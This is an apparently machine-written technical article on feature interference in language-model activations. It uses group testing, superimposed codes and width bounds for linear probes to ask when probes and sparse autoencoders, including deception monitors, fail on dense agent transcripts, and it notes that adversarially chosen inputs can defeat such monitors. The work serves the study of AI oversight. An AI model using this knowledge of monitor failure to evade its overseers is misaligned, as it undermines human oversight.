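# Feature interference when many concepts are active at once

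## Overlapping features and why many at once could be a problem

Feature interference is error in the measurement of one concept inside a neural network, caused by other concepts that are active at the same time. It follows from the widely held view that a layer of a language model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some of the concepts must overlap. A tool for detecting one concept, such as deception, might therefore work well on a short, plain sentence but badly on the transcript of an AI agent at work, which mixes code, emails, error messages and instructions. Whether this happens in practice is an open question, partly because monitors can fail on long text for several other reasons.

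A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, each layer of the model holds a list of d numbers called the activation vector, where d is the layer's width. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French. Many features seem to correspond to directions in the space of activation vectors, with each vector being roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by that feature's value. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis.

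Linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both rely on it. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of an activation vector's entries and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers choose a property beforehand and fit the weights on labelled examples of it. An SAE is a network trained to reconstruct activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions, without anyone naming the properties first. Both tools are decoders, meaning rules that turn an activation vector back into feature values.

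### Three directions in a plane

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. Suppose that a layer of width 2 holds three features all the same (French, cooking and law) and that each has an arrow of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two. This is superposition: more features than dimensions, with directions that overlap. The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, here −½ for every pair. The simplest way to read a feature is to take the component of the activation vector along its arrow. If each active feature has the value 1, the readings are:

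| Active features | French | Cooking | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| French and cooking | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| French, cooking and law | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only French is active, its reading is correct, but the other two readings are −½ instead of 0. A ReLU, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, corrects both, so the plane can represent three features without error when only one is active. When cooking is active too, each of the two present features lowers the other's reading to ½. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the activation vector is zero, as it is for a text with none of the three. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses this arrangement to point out that no decoder can tell whether all three features are active or none are.

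In the row with two active features, the problem is a poor choice of decoder. French and cooking fall exactly at the threshold of one half, but a threshold of one quarter would catch both and still leave law unflagged, so the vector does contain the information. When all three features are active, the vector no longer contains it, and a better decoder would not help.

### The general formula

Write zᵢ for the value of feature i and cᵢⱼ for the overlap between the directions of features i and j. If every direction has length 1, then

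reading of feature i = zᵢ + Σ zⱼcᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other active features j. That sum is the interference. A positive total inflates the reading and a negative total deflates it.

In the triangle every overlap is negative, so the only possible errors are false negatives. Five features spaced evenly around the plane, 72 degrees apart, can also produce false positives, because each has an overlap of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the two features further round. With a threshold of 0.5, if a feature is absent but both its neighbours are active, its reading is 0.62, a false positive. If it is present with only one of the further features, its reading is 0.19, a false negative. Lowering the threshold below 0.19 would detect the missed feature, but then a single active neighbour would cause a false positive.

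A probe doesn't have to point in the same direction as the feature it reads. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore defines cᵢⱼ as the overlap between the probe for feature i and the direction of feature j. In its example, the "cat" and "happy" directions are partly aligned, but both features can be read exactly because each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's direction. When there are more features than dimensions, no set of probes can achieve this for every pair at once. Training can still reduce a probe's overlap with the features that most often interfere with it, so the overlap between feature directions alone doesn't determine how much interference a good probe will have.

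### Where the idea comes from

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) is the standard demonstration that training can produce overlapping features. The researchers trained very small networks to pass a list of made-up features through a layer narrower than the list and then rebuild it. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, so they could control how often features were active. In one experiment, the networks had 5 dimensions for 20 features of decreasing importance. When every feature was always active, the network gave the five most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser (more rarely active), it stored more of them in overlapping directions, beginning with the less important. Networks without a ReLU at the output never overlapped features, however sparse they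 were.

When features are rare, nearly all the inputs that matter to the training error have just one feature active. On those inputs, the ReLU alone removes negative interference, and a small negative bias before the ReLU also removes small positive interference. Interference compounds on inputs with several active features, but these are so rare that they contribute little to the total error. This is the most natural reason to worry about dense contexts, meaning inputs that bring in many concepts. Training fits the layout of features to the usual amount of crowding, so the layout may handle an unusually crowded activation vector badly.

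In the same experiments, features that tended to appear together ended up nearly at right angles to each other where there was room, and the overlap fell on features that rarely appeared together. If real models do the same, the combinations common in ordinary text are the least exposed to interference. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about this kind of inference, writing that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they regarded the geometric findings as among the least certain.

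Later work found that interference can sometimes help. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaced the made-up features with real words, using inputs that recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a chunk of Wikipedia text. In networks with a very narrow layer, or with a training penalty on large weights, words that occur together developed partly aligned directions. The presence of "December" then helped to reconstruct "Christmas". However, this benefit depends on words appearing in their usual combinations. In a December payroll file that doesn't mention Christmas, the same overlap would wrongly raise the reading for "Christmas", and agent transcripts may well contain many such unusual combinations.

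### A definition that depends on the decoder

Shi and colleagues use Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition, which requires that every feature in the set overlap at least one other and that a single decoder recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Accuracy here is R², the share of a feature's variation that the decoder accounts for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

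Whether a layer seems to have kept a feature can depend on the decoder used. If two features point in opposite directions along a single line, the layer holds only one number, z₁ − z₂. A decoder with a ReLU treats a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second, so it errs only when both are active and cancel. If each feature is active independently with probability p, this decoder's R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.99 when p is 1%, 0.75 at 20% and 0.5 at one third. The best linear decoder scores 0.5 at every p, because half of the variation on the line always comes from the other feature. At 1%, someone with only a linear decoder would conclude that the layer had lost both features, even though the ReLU decoder recovers them almost perfectly, so a weak probe result is poor evidence that a model lacks a feature.

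Because R² is an average over inputs, features can comfortably meet the definition and still be unreadable on the rare inputs where many are active. When two features are each active on 1% of inputs, R² is 0.99 even though the readout fails completely on the one input in 10,000 where both occur. A monitor tested on ordinary text could likewise have an excellent average score but fail on rare inputs where many features are active.

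All of this assumes that real layers are in superposition, for which the evidence is considerable but indirect. Shi and colleagues report no trained network in which anyone has listed a layer's features, fixed a decoder and an accuracy, and counted more recoverable features than dimensions.

### What the worry about dense contexts requires

The argument that monitors will fail on rich text because of superposition depends on four further claims, all of which must be true.

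1. **The active count at a position rises with the richness of the text.** The active count, written k, is the number of features present in one activation vector. A long transcript can mention hundreds of subjects and still have only a few of them active at any one token, since each position has its own vector. On the other hand, a model's attention mechanism carries information forward from earlier tokens, so a late position could hold traces of much that came before. Direct evidence is hard to get, not least because the count an SAE reports depends partly on settings its trainers chose.

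2. **Interference rises with the active count.** Each additional active feature adds a term to the sum, but terms of opposite sign cancel, and correlated features can even help. How fast the total grows depends on whether the terms line up.

3. **The decoder in use fails at that level of interference.** Group testing, through its bound on what are called disjunct matrices, gives an early account of how much width a simple reading rule needs if it is to work for every combination. A probe in practice has to deal only with the combinations that occur, and a nonlinear decoder may succeed where a linear one fails.

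4. **The failures that people observe come from interference and not from something else.** Long transcripts differ from short ones in many ways besides the number of concepts in them.

Suppose a monitor misses more harmful transcripts as they get longer. Interference would produce that pattern, but so would a pooling rule (which combines scores at many token positions into one score for the whole input) that averages away a brief signal, or a probe that had learned to react to keywords.

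Length can also make a monitor look better than it is. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests a detector that uses a model's internal activations to spot failed agent runs, on a corpus of 660 runs. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.787, where AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, and 0.5 is chance. Transcript length alone reached 0.640, and the number of steps alone reached 0.716. Failed runs were longer than successful ones on airline tasks but slightly shorter on retail tasks. A detector that had partly learned to use length would therefore get worse when moved from airline to retail transcripts, and someone looking only at the scores could easily blame the drop on too many concepts being active at once. To attribute a failure to interference, an experiment has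 to vary the number of active concepts while holding length, position and wording fixed, or at least measuring them.

### A running example

To test these claims with one set of numbers, suppose a layer has width d = 4,096, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta. The layer represents a million features (m = 1,000,000), or about 244 per dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and a monitor reports a feature as present when its reading exceeds one half.

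The figure of one million features is an assumption. Shi and colleagues note that researchers have trained SAEs with up to 33.5 million learned directions on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, but trainers choose an SAE's size, so it doesn't show how many features the model contains. Using only the values 0 and 1 is a simplification, since real features vary in strength.

With these numbers, some overlap is unavoidable. If all the directions have length 1, the average squared overlap between two different features is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), however the directions are arranged. The square root of this bound is about 0.016, or one sixty-fourth. Related features may overlap far more than this, and unrelated ones less. At this typical overlap, one other active feature shifts a reading by about 0.016, far too little to move it across a threshold half a unit away. An error would take dozens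 of active features, most of them shifting the reading in the same direction.

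## Group testing and superimposed codes

Statisticians and librarians studied how to read many items from a few shared measurements decades before anyone trained a large neural network. In 1943 the US government was testing the blood of every man called up for military service for syphilis. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing several men's samples and testing the mixture. If nobody in the group has the infection, one negative result clears them all. If anybody has it, the mixture tests positive and the laboratory retests each man. With groups of n men and a share r of them infected, the expected number of tests per man is

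1/n + 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The first term accounts for the group test, and the rest is the chance that the group needs retesting. When 1% of men have the infection, testing in groups of 11 cuts the number of tests by 80%. When 30% have it, the best group size is three, which saves only 1%. Pooling is useful only when positives are rare, just as superposition is useful only when few features are active at once.

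Dorfman's second round depends on the results of the first. A layer of a neural network has no second round, since its d numbers are all there is to read. It is closer to non-adaptive group testing, which fixes all the groups in advance and puts each item in several of them. An item's pattern is the list of groups it belongs to, and a group tests positive if any of its members is active.

### From punched cards to codes

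Library card indexes used the same idea. Each card described one document and had a row of holes along its edge, but a collection might cover thousands of subjects, far too many to give each its own hole. In *Zatocoding Applied to Mechanical Organization of Knowledge*, Calvin Mooers described giving each subject a random pattern of several holes instead. The librarian notched the patterns for all of a document's subjects into the same row, where they could overlap. To find documents on a subject, a searcher pushed needles through the holes in its pattern, and the cards with notches at all of those holes fell out.

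Sometimes an unwanted card also fell out, because the notches for its own subjects happened to include every position in the search pattern. This was called a "false drop". If half of a card's holes are notched, each needle has about a one in two chance of meeting a notch, so the chance of a false drop with eight needles is about 1 in 256. Most systems therefore kept cards less than half notched.

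Kautz and Singleton (1964), in *Nonrandom Binary Superimposed Codes*, replaced the random patterns with designed ones. They defined two properties that a set of patterns can have, which Emad, Shen and Milenkovic (2011), in *Symmetric Group Testing and Superimposed Codes*, list under both their old and their modern names. "Uniquely decipherable" codes are now separable, and "zero-false-drop" codes are now disjunct. Both definitions treat a design as a matrix with a row for each test, a column for each item, and a 1 wherever the item belongs to the test:

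- A matrix is **k-separable** if any two different sets of up to k active items give different results.
- A matrix is **k-disjunct** if, for any k items and any other item, at least one test contains the other item and none of the k.

Separability means that the results determine the answer, though finding it may require trying every possible set. Disjunctness also makes the answer easy to find.

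### A small design by hand

Number nine tests 1 to 9 and write them in a three-by-three grid. Let each row, each column and each diagonal be an item, counting diagonals that run off one edge and continue at the opposite one. This gives 12 items with three tests each:

| Item | Tests | Item | Tests | Item | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | E | 2, 5, 8 | I | 3, 4, 8 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | F | 3, 6, 9 | J | 3, 5, 7 |
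| C | 7, 8, 9 | G | 1, 5, 9 | K | 1, 6, 8 |
| D | 1, 4, 7 | H | 2, 6, 7 | L | 2, 4, 9 |

The simple decoder declares an item present if all its tests are positive. Suppose A and D are active. Tests 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 are positive, and tests 5, 6, 8 and 9 are negative. Each of the other ten items belongs to at least one negative test, so the decoder returns only A and D. It succeeds for every pair because any two items share at most one test, so two active items can make at most two of an absent item's three tests positive. This makes the design 2-disjunct.

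Three active items can cover an absent one. If A, D and G are active, only tests 6 and 8 are negative. Neither J nor L belongs to those tests, so the decoder wrongly reports both. No other decoder could do better, because A, J and L would produce the same results as A, D and G. If A, B and C are active, all nine tests are positive, so all 12 items look present.

The decoder still gets 72 of the 220 possible sets of three right, including A, D and J. The worst-case guarantee ends at k = 2 because it must hold for every set of a given size.

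### Why the simple decoder needs disjunctness

*Group Testing*, a 2019 survey, calls the simple decoder COMP. COMP never misses an active item, since an active item makes all its own tests positive. It can err only by reporting an absent item when active items have made all of that item's tests positive. A k-disjunct design prevents this error for every set of up to k active items. The condition is also necessary, because in any other design some k items cover another item, and COMP wrongly reports that item when exactly those k are active.

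Even the best possible decoder extends the simple decoder's worst-case guarantee by at most one active item. If some k − 1 items cover another item, then when those k − 1 are active, the results are the same whether or not the other item is active too. Both possible sets have at most k members, so the design isn't k-separable. Every k-separable design must therefore be (k − 1)-disjunct, a fact that Shangguan and Ge (2015) use in *New bounds on the number of tests for disjunct matrices*.

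### How many tests a guarantee takes

The simplest lower bound comes from counting. With t yes-or-no tests there are 2ᵗ possible results, and each set of k active items must produce a different one. Since m items contain at least (m/k)ᵏ such sets, t must be at least k log₂(m/k), as Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan (2014) show in *Finding Defectives*. For a million items and k = 100, that is 1,329 tests. An exact count of the sets shows that 4,096 tests, the width in the running example, can't distinguish all sets of 314 active items among a million.

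In 1982 D'yachkov and Rykov proved that non-adaptive tests need many more, of order (k²/log k) log m. Füredi (1996), in *On r-Cover-free Families*, gives a two-page proof of a slightly weaker version:

1. Choose a number w. A group of w tests is private to an item if that item belongs to all of them and no other item does. Different items have different private groups, so the number of items with a private group is at most the number of ways to choose w tests from t.
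2. Take an item with no private group. For any w of its tests, some other item belongs to all w. Others can therefore cover its tests w at a time, and k of them can cover kw. In a k-disjunct design, the item must belong to more than kw tests to escape this.
3. Such items can't share many tests either. By the same reasoning, a second one must have more than (k − 1)w tests outside the first, a third more than (k − 2)w outside the first two, and so on. Together, k + 1 of them would occupy more than k(k + 1)w/2 tests.
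4. If w is about 2t/k², that is more tests than exist. At most k items can therefore lack a private group, and nearly all of the m items must have one.

Items that belong to fewer than w tests need a short separate argument. Taking logarithms then shows that t is at least about k² log m/(4 log k). D'yachkov and Rykov's harder proof replaces the 4 with a 2, but Ngo and Rudra (2011) point out in *Lower Bounds* that it works only in the limit as k and m both go to infinity.

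For the running example, a bound that holds at finite sizes is more useful. Füredi's inequality is one, and it shows that 4,096 tests can't guarantee k = 90 for a million items. *A proof of the strong Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture* (Hu and Zhang, 2026) proves a 1985 conjecture that a k-disjunct design with more items than tests has at least (k + 1)² tests. For k = 64 that is 4,225, so 4,096 tests can't guarantee even k = 64, whether for a million items or for 4,097. *The asymptotic Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture* (Huang and Liu, 2026) had just proved a slightly lower bound, k² + k + 2. Hu and Zhang's theorem also shows that no 2-disjunct design with eight tests has more than eight items, so the nine-test design above is as small as possible.

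Hu and Zhang's proof starts from the fact that if there are more columns than rows, the columns are linearly dependent. Two separate collections of items therefore have the same total when each item is given a suitable positive weight. Each item in one collection then lies inside the union of the other, and disjunctness requires at least k + 1 items of the other collection to cover it. Hu and Zhang combine these requirements with an inequality about weighted coverings to reach (k + 1)².

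### Designs that come close

Random designs nearly match the D'yachkov–Rykov bound. One such design splits the tests into blocks of 2k and puts each item in one randomly chosen test per block. Within a block, the chance that an absent item shares its test with any of k active items is at most k/2k, or one half. With b blocks, the chance that this happens in every block is at most 1/2ᵇ. The design fails if this happens for any choice of one absent item and k active ones, and there are at most mᵏ⁺¹ such choices. When b is just above (k + 1) log₂ m, the chance of any failure is below 1, so some design has no failures. It uses b blocks of 2k tests, a total of order k² log m.

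Kautz and Singleton's deterministic construction assigns each item its own polynomial with c coefficients from a finite field, a number system with q elements in which addition and multiplication work as usual. The tests form q blocks of q tests, one block for each value of x. In each block, an item joins the test that matches its polynomial's value at x. Two different polynomials with c coefficients agree at no more than c − 1 values of x. Each active item can therefore cover at most c − 1 of an absent item's q tests, so the design is k-disjunct if k(c − 1) is less than q.

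With q = 64 and c = 4, this gives 4,096 tests that can handle 16.8 million items, with a guarantee up to k = 21. Guarantees for smaller k need far fewer tests. *Superimposed Codes and Threshold Group Testing* (D'yachkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2014) lists a design of this family with 800 tests for 1,048,576 items and k = 8. For a million items and 4,096 tests, the largest active count with a worst-case guarantee is therefore between 21 and 63.

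### Allowing rare errors

The extra factor of k comes from requiring the design to work for every set of k active items. A random design that has to work only for most sets can be much smaller. For a given set, at most m absent items could wrongly appear present, instead of mᵏ⁺¹ combinations to exclude. Slightly more than log₂ m blocks therefore make an error unlikely, which gives a total of order k log m tests. *Group Testing* analyses COMP in the same way, by adding up each absent item's probability of appearing in no negative test.

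The running example shows how quickly this kind of success can disappear. Take 4,096 tests and a million items, and let each item join each test independently with probability p = 1/101. A test clears an absent item if it contains that item and none of the k active ones, which has probability p(1 − p)ᵏ. The item looks present if no test clears it, so the chance of a false positive for that item is

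(1 − p(1 − p)ᵏ)⁴⁰⁹⁶

| Active items (k) | Share of tests positive | Chance that an absent item looks present | Expected false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 0.00000000002 | 0.00002 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.0000003 | 0.3 |
| 150 | 78% | 0.0001 | 109 |
| 200 | 86% | 0.004 | 3,900 |
| 300 | 95% | 0.13 | 129,000 |
| 400 | 98% | 0.47 | 469,000 |

The decoder still returns exactly the right set at least 70% of the time at k = 100, which is far above any k for which exact recovery could be guaranteed. Tripling the active count to 300 multiplies the expected false positives by more than 400,000. Each item belongs to about 41 tests on average. At k = 100, about 15 of an absent item's tests are negative, and any one of them is enough to rule the item out. At k = 300, only about two are negative, and 13% of absent items have none. The tests are then saturated, meaning that nearly all of them are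 positive, so a positive result provides very little information.

The third column gives the false positive rate for a monitor that watches a single item. This rate rises from 0.4% at k = 200 to 13% at k = 300.

Some of the false positives occur because the design is used at a higher load than it was built for. The probability 1/101 is best for k = 100, and 1/301 is best for k = 300. Using 1/301 would reduce the expected false positives at k = 300 from 129,000 to about 6,600, but raise them at k = 100 from 0.3 to 57. A similar problem may affect Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, because training fitted their layout to the number of features usually active at once.

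A better decoder couldn't solve the problem at k = 300 with the original design. A test that is positive 95% of the time provides at most 0.29 bits of information, so all 4,096 tests provide fewer than 1,200 bits. Identifying one set of 300 items from a million takes about 3,900 bits.

### Sums instead of yes or no

In a neural network, dimensions correspond to tests and features to items. Like a notched card, an activation vector holds many overlapping patterns in a fixed amount of space. In both cases, several active features can together imitate an absent one even if none of them resembles it much individually. The difference between guaranteed and typical success also applies to networks, and a layout may likewise work well up to some number of active features and badly beyond it.

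A dimension holds a real number, which every active feature may increase or decrease, whereas a group test gives only a yes or no. The table of false positives therefore doesn't predict the false positives in a layer of width 4,096.

Erdős and Rényi studied an additive form of group testing in *On Two Problems of Information Theory*. Some coins are false and lighter than the rest, and weighing a group of coins gives the number of false ones in it, rather than just whether there are any. In the nine-test design, this sum preserves enough information to distinguish A, D and G from A, J and L, which yes-or-no tests confuse. The count on test 1 is 3 for the first set and 1 for the second. But counting can't distinguish A, B and C from D, E and F, because both sets give a count of 1 on all nine tests.

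With well-chosen groups, counting the active items in each group takes far fewer tests to guarantee finding them all than checking whether there are any. In Kowalski and Pajak's *Scalable and Efficient Non-adaptive Deterministic Group Testing*, identifying any set of up to k active items among m takes at least order k² log m/log k yes-or-no tests, but only order k log(m/k)/log k counting tests. The paper also studies tests that count up to a cap and report the cap for anything higher. A cap of about √k, which is 10 for k = 100, already brings the number of tests close to what full counting needs. The quadratic growth for yes-or-no tests therefore comes from saturation, since their result stops changing after the first active item.

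In threshold group testing, a test is positive only if at least ℓ of its members are active. With ℓ = 2, the nine-test design can't identify pairs. When A and D are active, only test 1 is positive, and the same is true of A and G, or any other pair that shares test 1. D'yachkov and colleagues show that with any kind of test whose result stops changing at ℓ active members, a guarantee still requires at least order k² log m/(ℓ² log k) tests. A linear probe applies its threshold only once, after combining all d numbers, so detail that a threshold test discards can still affect the probe's result.

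The other important difference is that activations can be positive or negative. In group testing, an active item can only turn tests positive, so COMP never misses one. As Emad and colleagues point out, a negative result is also much more informative than a positive one, because it clears every member of the group at once. Neither is true of activations. A zero in one dimension doesn't clear any feature, because it may mean that no active feature uses that dimension or that two use it with opposite signs. Active features can also hide one another, as French, cooking and law did when all three were active in a plane, so real layers can produce false negatives that group testing rules out.

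Contributions from unrelated features also partly cancel, which reduces interference. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a paper on computing with overlapping features, a probe of length 1 picks up interference of order √(k/d) when k features are active. With d = 4,096, that is about 0.16 at k = 100 and 0.27 at k = 300. The interference grows gradually and never reaches a ceiling at which every reading is positive.

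Ericson and Györfi's *Superimposed Codes in Rⁿ* extends the theory of superimposed codes to real vectors, the version closest to activations. Each item has a unit vector, and the sums of any two different sets of up to k vectors must lie at least a fixed distance apart. For large designs, a width of order k log m/log k is enough, about the same as for counting tests. But this ensures only that the sum determines the set. Finding the set may require comparing the activation vector with every possible sum, which a linear probe cannot do. A guarantee for linear probes again requires a width that grows almost as fast as k².

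## Reading every combination with linear probes

Garg and colleagues proved this near-quadratic law for linear probes in February 2026. They asked how wide a layer must be for linear probes to read all m of its features correctly, whichever k of them are active. The required width grows only logarithmically with m, so at a fixed k, a modest increase in width makes room for far more features. Doubling k, however, roughly quadruples the required width.

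### Storing features and reading them

Garg and colleagues separate the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, linear storage and linear reading. A layer stores features linearly if its activation vector is the sum of zᵢaᵢ over all features, where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is its representation vector. The features are also linearly readable if a linear probe can approximately recover each zᵢ by taking the inner product of the activation vector with a probe vector bᵢ. Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, relies on linear storage, while probing relies on both.

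Features can be stored linearly even when no linear probe can read any of them accurately. The earlier pair of opposite features on a single line is an example.

As in the "cat" and "happy" example, interference depends on each probe's response to each feature, which is the inner product of bᵢ with aⱼ. Garg and colleagues give a more extreme example. They start with nearly orthogonal vectors and choose two new directions, orthogonal to each other and to everything else. They then add three times one direction to every representation vector and three times the other to every probe vector. Any two representation vectors now have a cosine of about 0.9, and each probe has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own feature, but the responses are unchanged, so the probes work as well as before. This can happen only with long vectors. If all the vectors have length close to 1 and the readings are accurate,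 each probe must point nearly the same way as its feature, and different features must be nearly orthogonal. High cosines between feature directions found in a real model are therefore weak evidence of interference unless researchers also check the probes.

The guarantee that Garg and colleagues study is strict. Every probe's reading must be within ε of the true value for every input with at most k active features, each with a value between −1 and 1. They prove two bounds, with constants that depend on ε:

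- A width of order k² log m is enough.
- A width of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

### Why k² log m is enough

The proof uses each feature's own direction as its probe.

1. Choose m vectors of length 1 whose overlaps are all smaller than ε/k.
2. A probe then reads its own feature at exactly the right value. At most k other features are active, and each shifts the reading by less than ε/k, so the total error is below ε.
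3. To show that such vectors exist, fill each one with random entries of +1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap of two vectors is then an average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the chance that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2).
4. There are fewer than m²/2 pairs. Once d is larger than 4 ln m/μ², the chance that any pair exceeds μ is below 1, so some arrangement has no such pair. Setting μ = ε/k gives a width of 4k² ln m/ε².

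The required width grows with the square of k because doubling k halves the overlap that each pair may have, and halving the overlap takes four times the width.

In the running example, with ε = ½, this formula comes to about 221k². It requires a width of 3,537 for four active features and 5,526 for five, so at a width of 4,096 the guarantee covers up to four. At k = 100 the formula gives 2.2 million dimensions, which is useless because a million would be enough to give every feature its own dimension.

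The same reading rule appeared earlier in work on summarising large databases. Nelson, Nguyễn and Woodruff (2012), in *On Deterministic Sketching and Streaming for Sparse Recovery and Norm Estimation*, bound its error by the largest overlap times the total strength of the other entries. In a neural network, ten features at a tenth of full strength would therefore add as much to the bound as one at full strength. Nelson and colleagues also explain why a guarantee for every input is useful. A random design that works with high probability on any fixed input may still fail on inputs chosen by someone who has seen its earlier outputs. A monitor faces this risk if an attacker can try many inputs and watch how it responds.

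### Why the width must grow almost as k²

To prove the lower bound, we can put all the responses in an m × m matrix, with a row for each probe and a column for each feature. If the probes read every feature perfectly, this would be the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere, and rank m (m linearly independent rows). But every response passes through d dimensions, so the rank is at most d. The proof therefore needs to show that a matrix close to the identity can't have a low rank.

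In *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, Alon proves that if an n × n matrix has ones on the diagonal and every other entry is at most μ in absolute value, where μ is between 1/√n and ½, then its rank is at least of order log n/(μ² log(1/μ)).

The proof begins with symmetric matrices. The eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least n²/d. The squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries, which is at most n + n²μ². So d is at least n/(1 + nμ²), or about 1/μ² when n is large.

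Alon gains the factor of log n by raising every entry to a power p. The ones don't change, and the other entries shrink to at most μᵖ, while the rank rises to at most the binomial coefficient C(d + p − 1, p). The theorem follows from choosing p so that μᵖ is about 1/√n and applying the eigenvalue step to the new matrix.

Used on the whole matrix of responses, the theorem would reveal only one probe with one strong interferer. Breaking the guarantee takes k interferers that all push the same probe the same way. Garg and colleagues find them as follows:

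1. Suppose the width is below the lower bound. Say that two features interfere if the probe for one responds to the other by more than ε/k in size. Alon's theorem, applied to the rows and columns of any r = m/(4k + 1) features, shows that at least two of them interfere.
2. Draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between any two that interfere. Every group of r points contains a line. Turán's theorem, a classic result about graphs, says that such a graph has at least m²/(2r) − m/2 lines.
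3. Each line stands for at least one large response in the matrix. Sharing these among the m rows, some probe must have at least m/(2r) − ½ interferers, which is exactly 2k.
4. By the pigeonhole principle, at least k of these 2k responses have the same sign. Activate those k features and no others. Their contributions add up to more than ε in size, although the probe's own feature is absent, so the guarantee fails.

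The argument never assumes that a probe points along its feature, so it covers every possible choice of probes.

### The same form as group testing

The result has almost the same form as the bound for disjunct matrices, which is of order (k²/log k) log m. This is a little surprising, because in group testing the quadratic growth disappears once tests count active items instead of only detecting them, and activations already add up contributions in this way. The quadratic growth returns here because a linear probe reads its feature in isolation, as the simple group-testing decoder does, and cannot first identify the other active features and subtract their effects. Nonlinear decoders can do this, and results from compressed sensing show that a width of order k log(m/k) is enough for them.

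Some group testing designs carry over directly. Kautz and Singleton's design with 4,096 tests puts each item in 64 tests, and any two items share at most three. Replacing each 1 with ⅛ turns the items into vectors of length 1 with overlaps between 0 and 3/64. If features take only the values 0 and 1, then when k features are active, a present feature reads at least 1 and an absent one reads at most 3k/64. A threshold just below 1 works for up to 21 active features, the same limit as in group testing.

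### Biases and activation functions

Neural networks aren't purely linear, since a layer usually adds a constant, called a bias, to each weighted sum and then applies an activation function such as a ReLU. Garg and colleagues show that this makes little difference to detection. If an input without the feature gets a reading at least as high as some input with it, that remains true after adding the same constant to both readings and applying any increasing function. So if a probe with a bias and an increasing activation function can tell presence from absence, a plain linear probe with a suitable threshold can too. Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for features that are either 0 or 1, with a separate threshold for each probe.

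A monitor with a threshold already ignores the small errors that the ReLU removes in the toy models, so adding a ReLU would not help it. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, studied when the toy models' decoder, including its bias and ReLU, identifies exactly the active features. In the worst case, it can handle k of order √d if all overlaps are equal in size, and of order √(d/log m) if the directions are random. Both results imply that the required width grows as k². Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, points out that the limit also applies to standard SAEs, whose encoders are a single linear map followed by an activation function.

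### How many features the running example can guarantee

With a feature's own direction as its probe, the guarantee depends on how small the largest overlap can be. The average squared overlap is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), so the largest overlap is at least the square root of that, about 1/64 in the running example. This limit is called the Welch bound. The proof applies the eigenvalue step again, this time to the matrix of overlaps, whose squared entries add up to at least m²/d. Subtracting m for the diagonal and dividing by the number of other entries, m(m − 1), gives the minimum average.

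Only equiangular tight frames, arrangements in which every overlap has the same size, meet the bound exactly. According to *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*, they can exist only if m is at most d(d + 1)/2, which here is 8.4 million. An arrangement that nearly meets the bound is good enough, and mutually unbiased sets of perpendicular axes provide one. Two sets are mutually unbiased if every axis in one has an overlap of exactly 1/√d in size with every axis in the other. *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (2008) gives the maximum number of such sets as d/2 + 1, which known constructions reach for certain powers of two. For d = 4,096, that makes 2,049 sets and 8.4 million directions, and any million of them will do because every overlap is either 0 or 1/64 in size.

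With these directions, linear probes with a threshold of one half are guaranteed to read any combination of up to 32 active features correctly. When 32 are active, an absent feature reads at most 32/64, which doesn't exceed the threshold, and a present feature reads at least 33/64. With 33 active, an absent feature could read 33/64, which would be a false positive.

Such bad combinations exist when all overlaps are equal in size. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that in an equiangular tight frame with more than d + 1 directions, every direction except possibly one has a fairly even balance of positive and negative overlaps, so each of those features has many others that could interfere with it in either direction. The triangle of French, cooking and law is different because it has exactly d + 1 directions, and all its overlaps are negative.

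Random directions do much worse. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices*, show that the largest overlap among them is close to 2√((ln m)/d), which is 0.116 in the running example. Four active features can then shift a reading by at most 0.46, but five could shift it by up to 0.58, so this bound guarantees correct readings only with up to four active features.

| Arrangement of a million directions in 4,096 dimensions | Largest overlap | Guaranteed active features |
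|---|---|---|
| Mutually unbiased axes | 0.0156 | 32 |
| Random | about 0.116 | 4 |

The figure for random directions is only slightly pessimistic. A feature's overlaps with the others average about zero, with a standard deviation of 1/64. Among a million overlaps, the eight largest average about 4.5 standard deviations. So almost any absent feature has eight others that, when active together, raise its reading to about 0.56.

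### Whether better probes could do more

These figures assume that each probe points along its own feature. Shi and colleagues warn that a limit on what we can prove from overlaps doesn't apply to every linear decoder. Garg and colleagues' lower bound does, but it has an unknown constant that makes it hard to use for a particular layer. A version of the eigenvalue step gives a figure without unknown constants.

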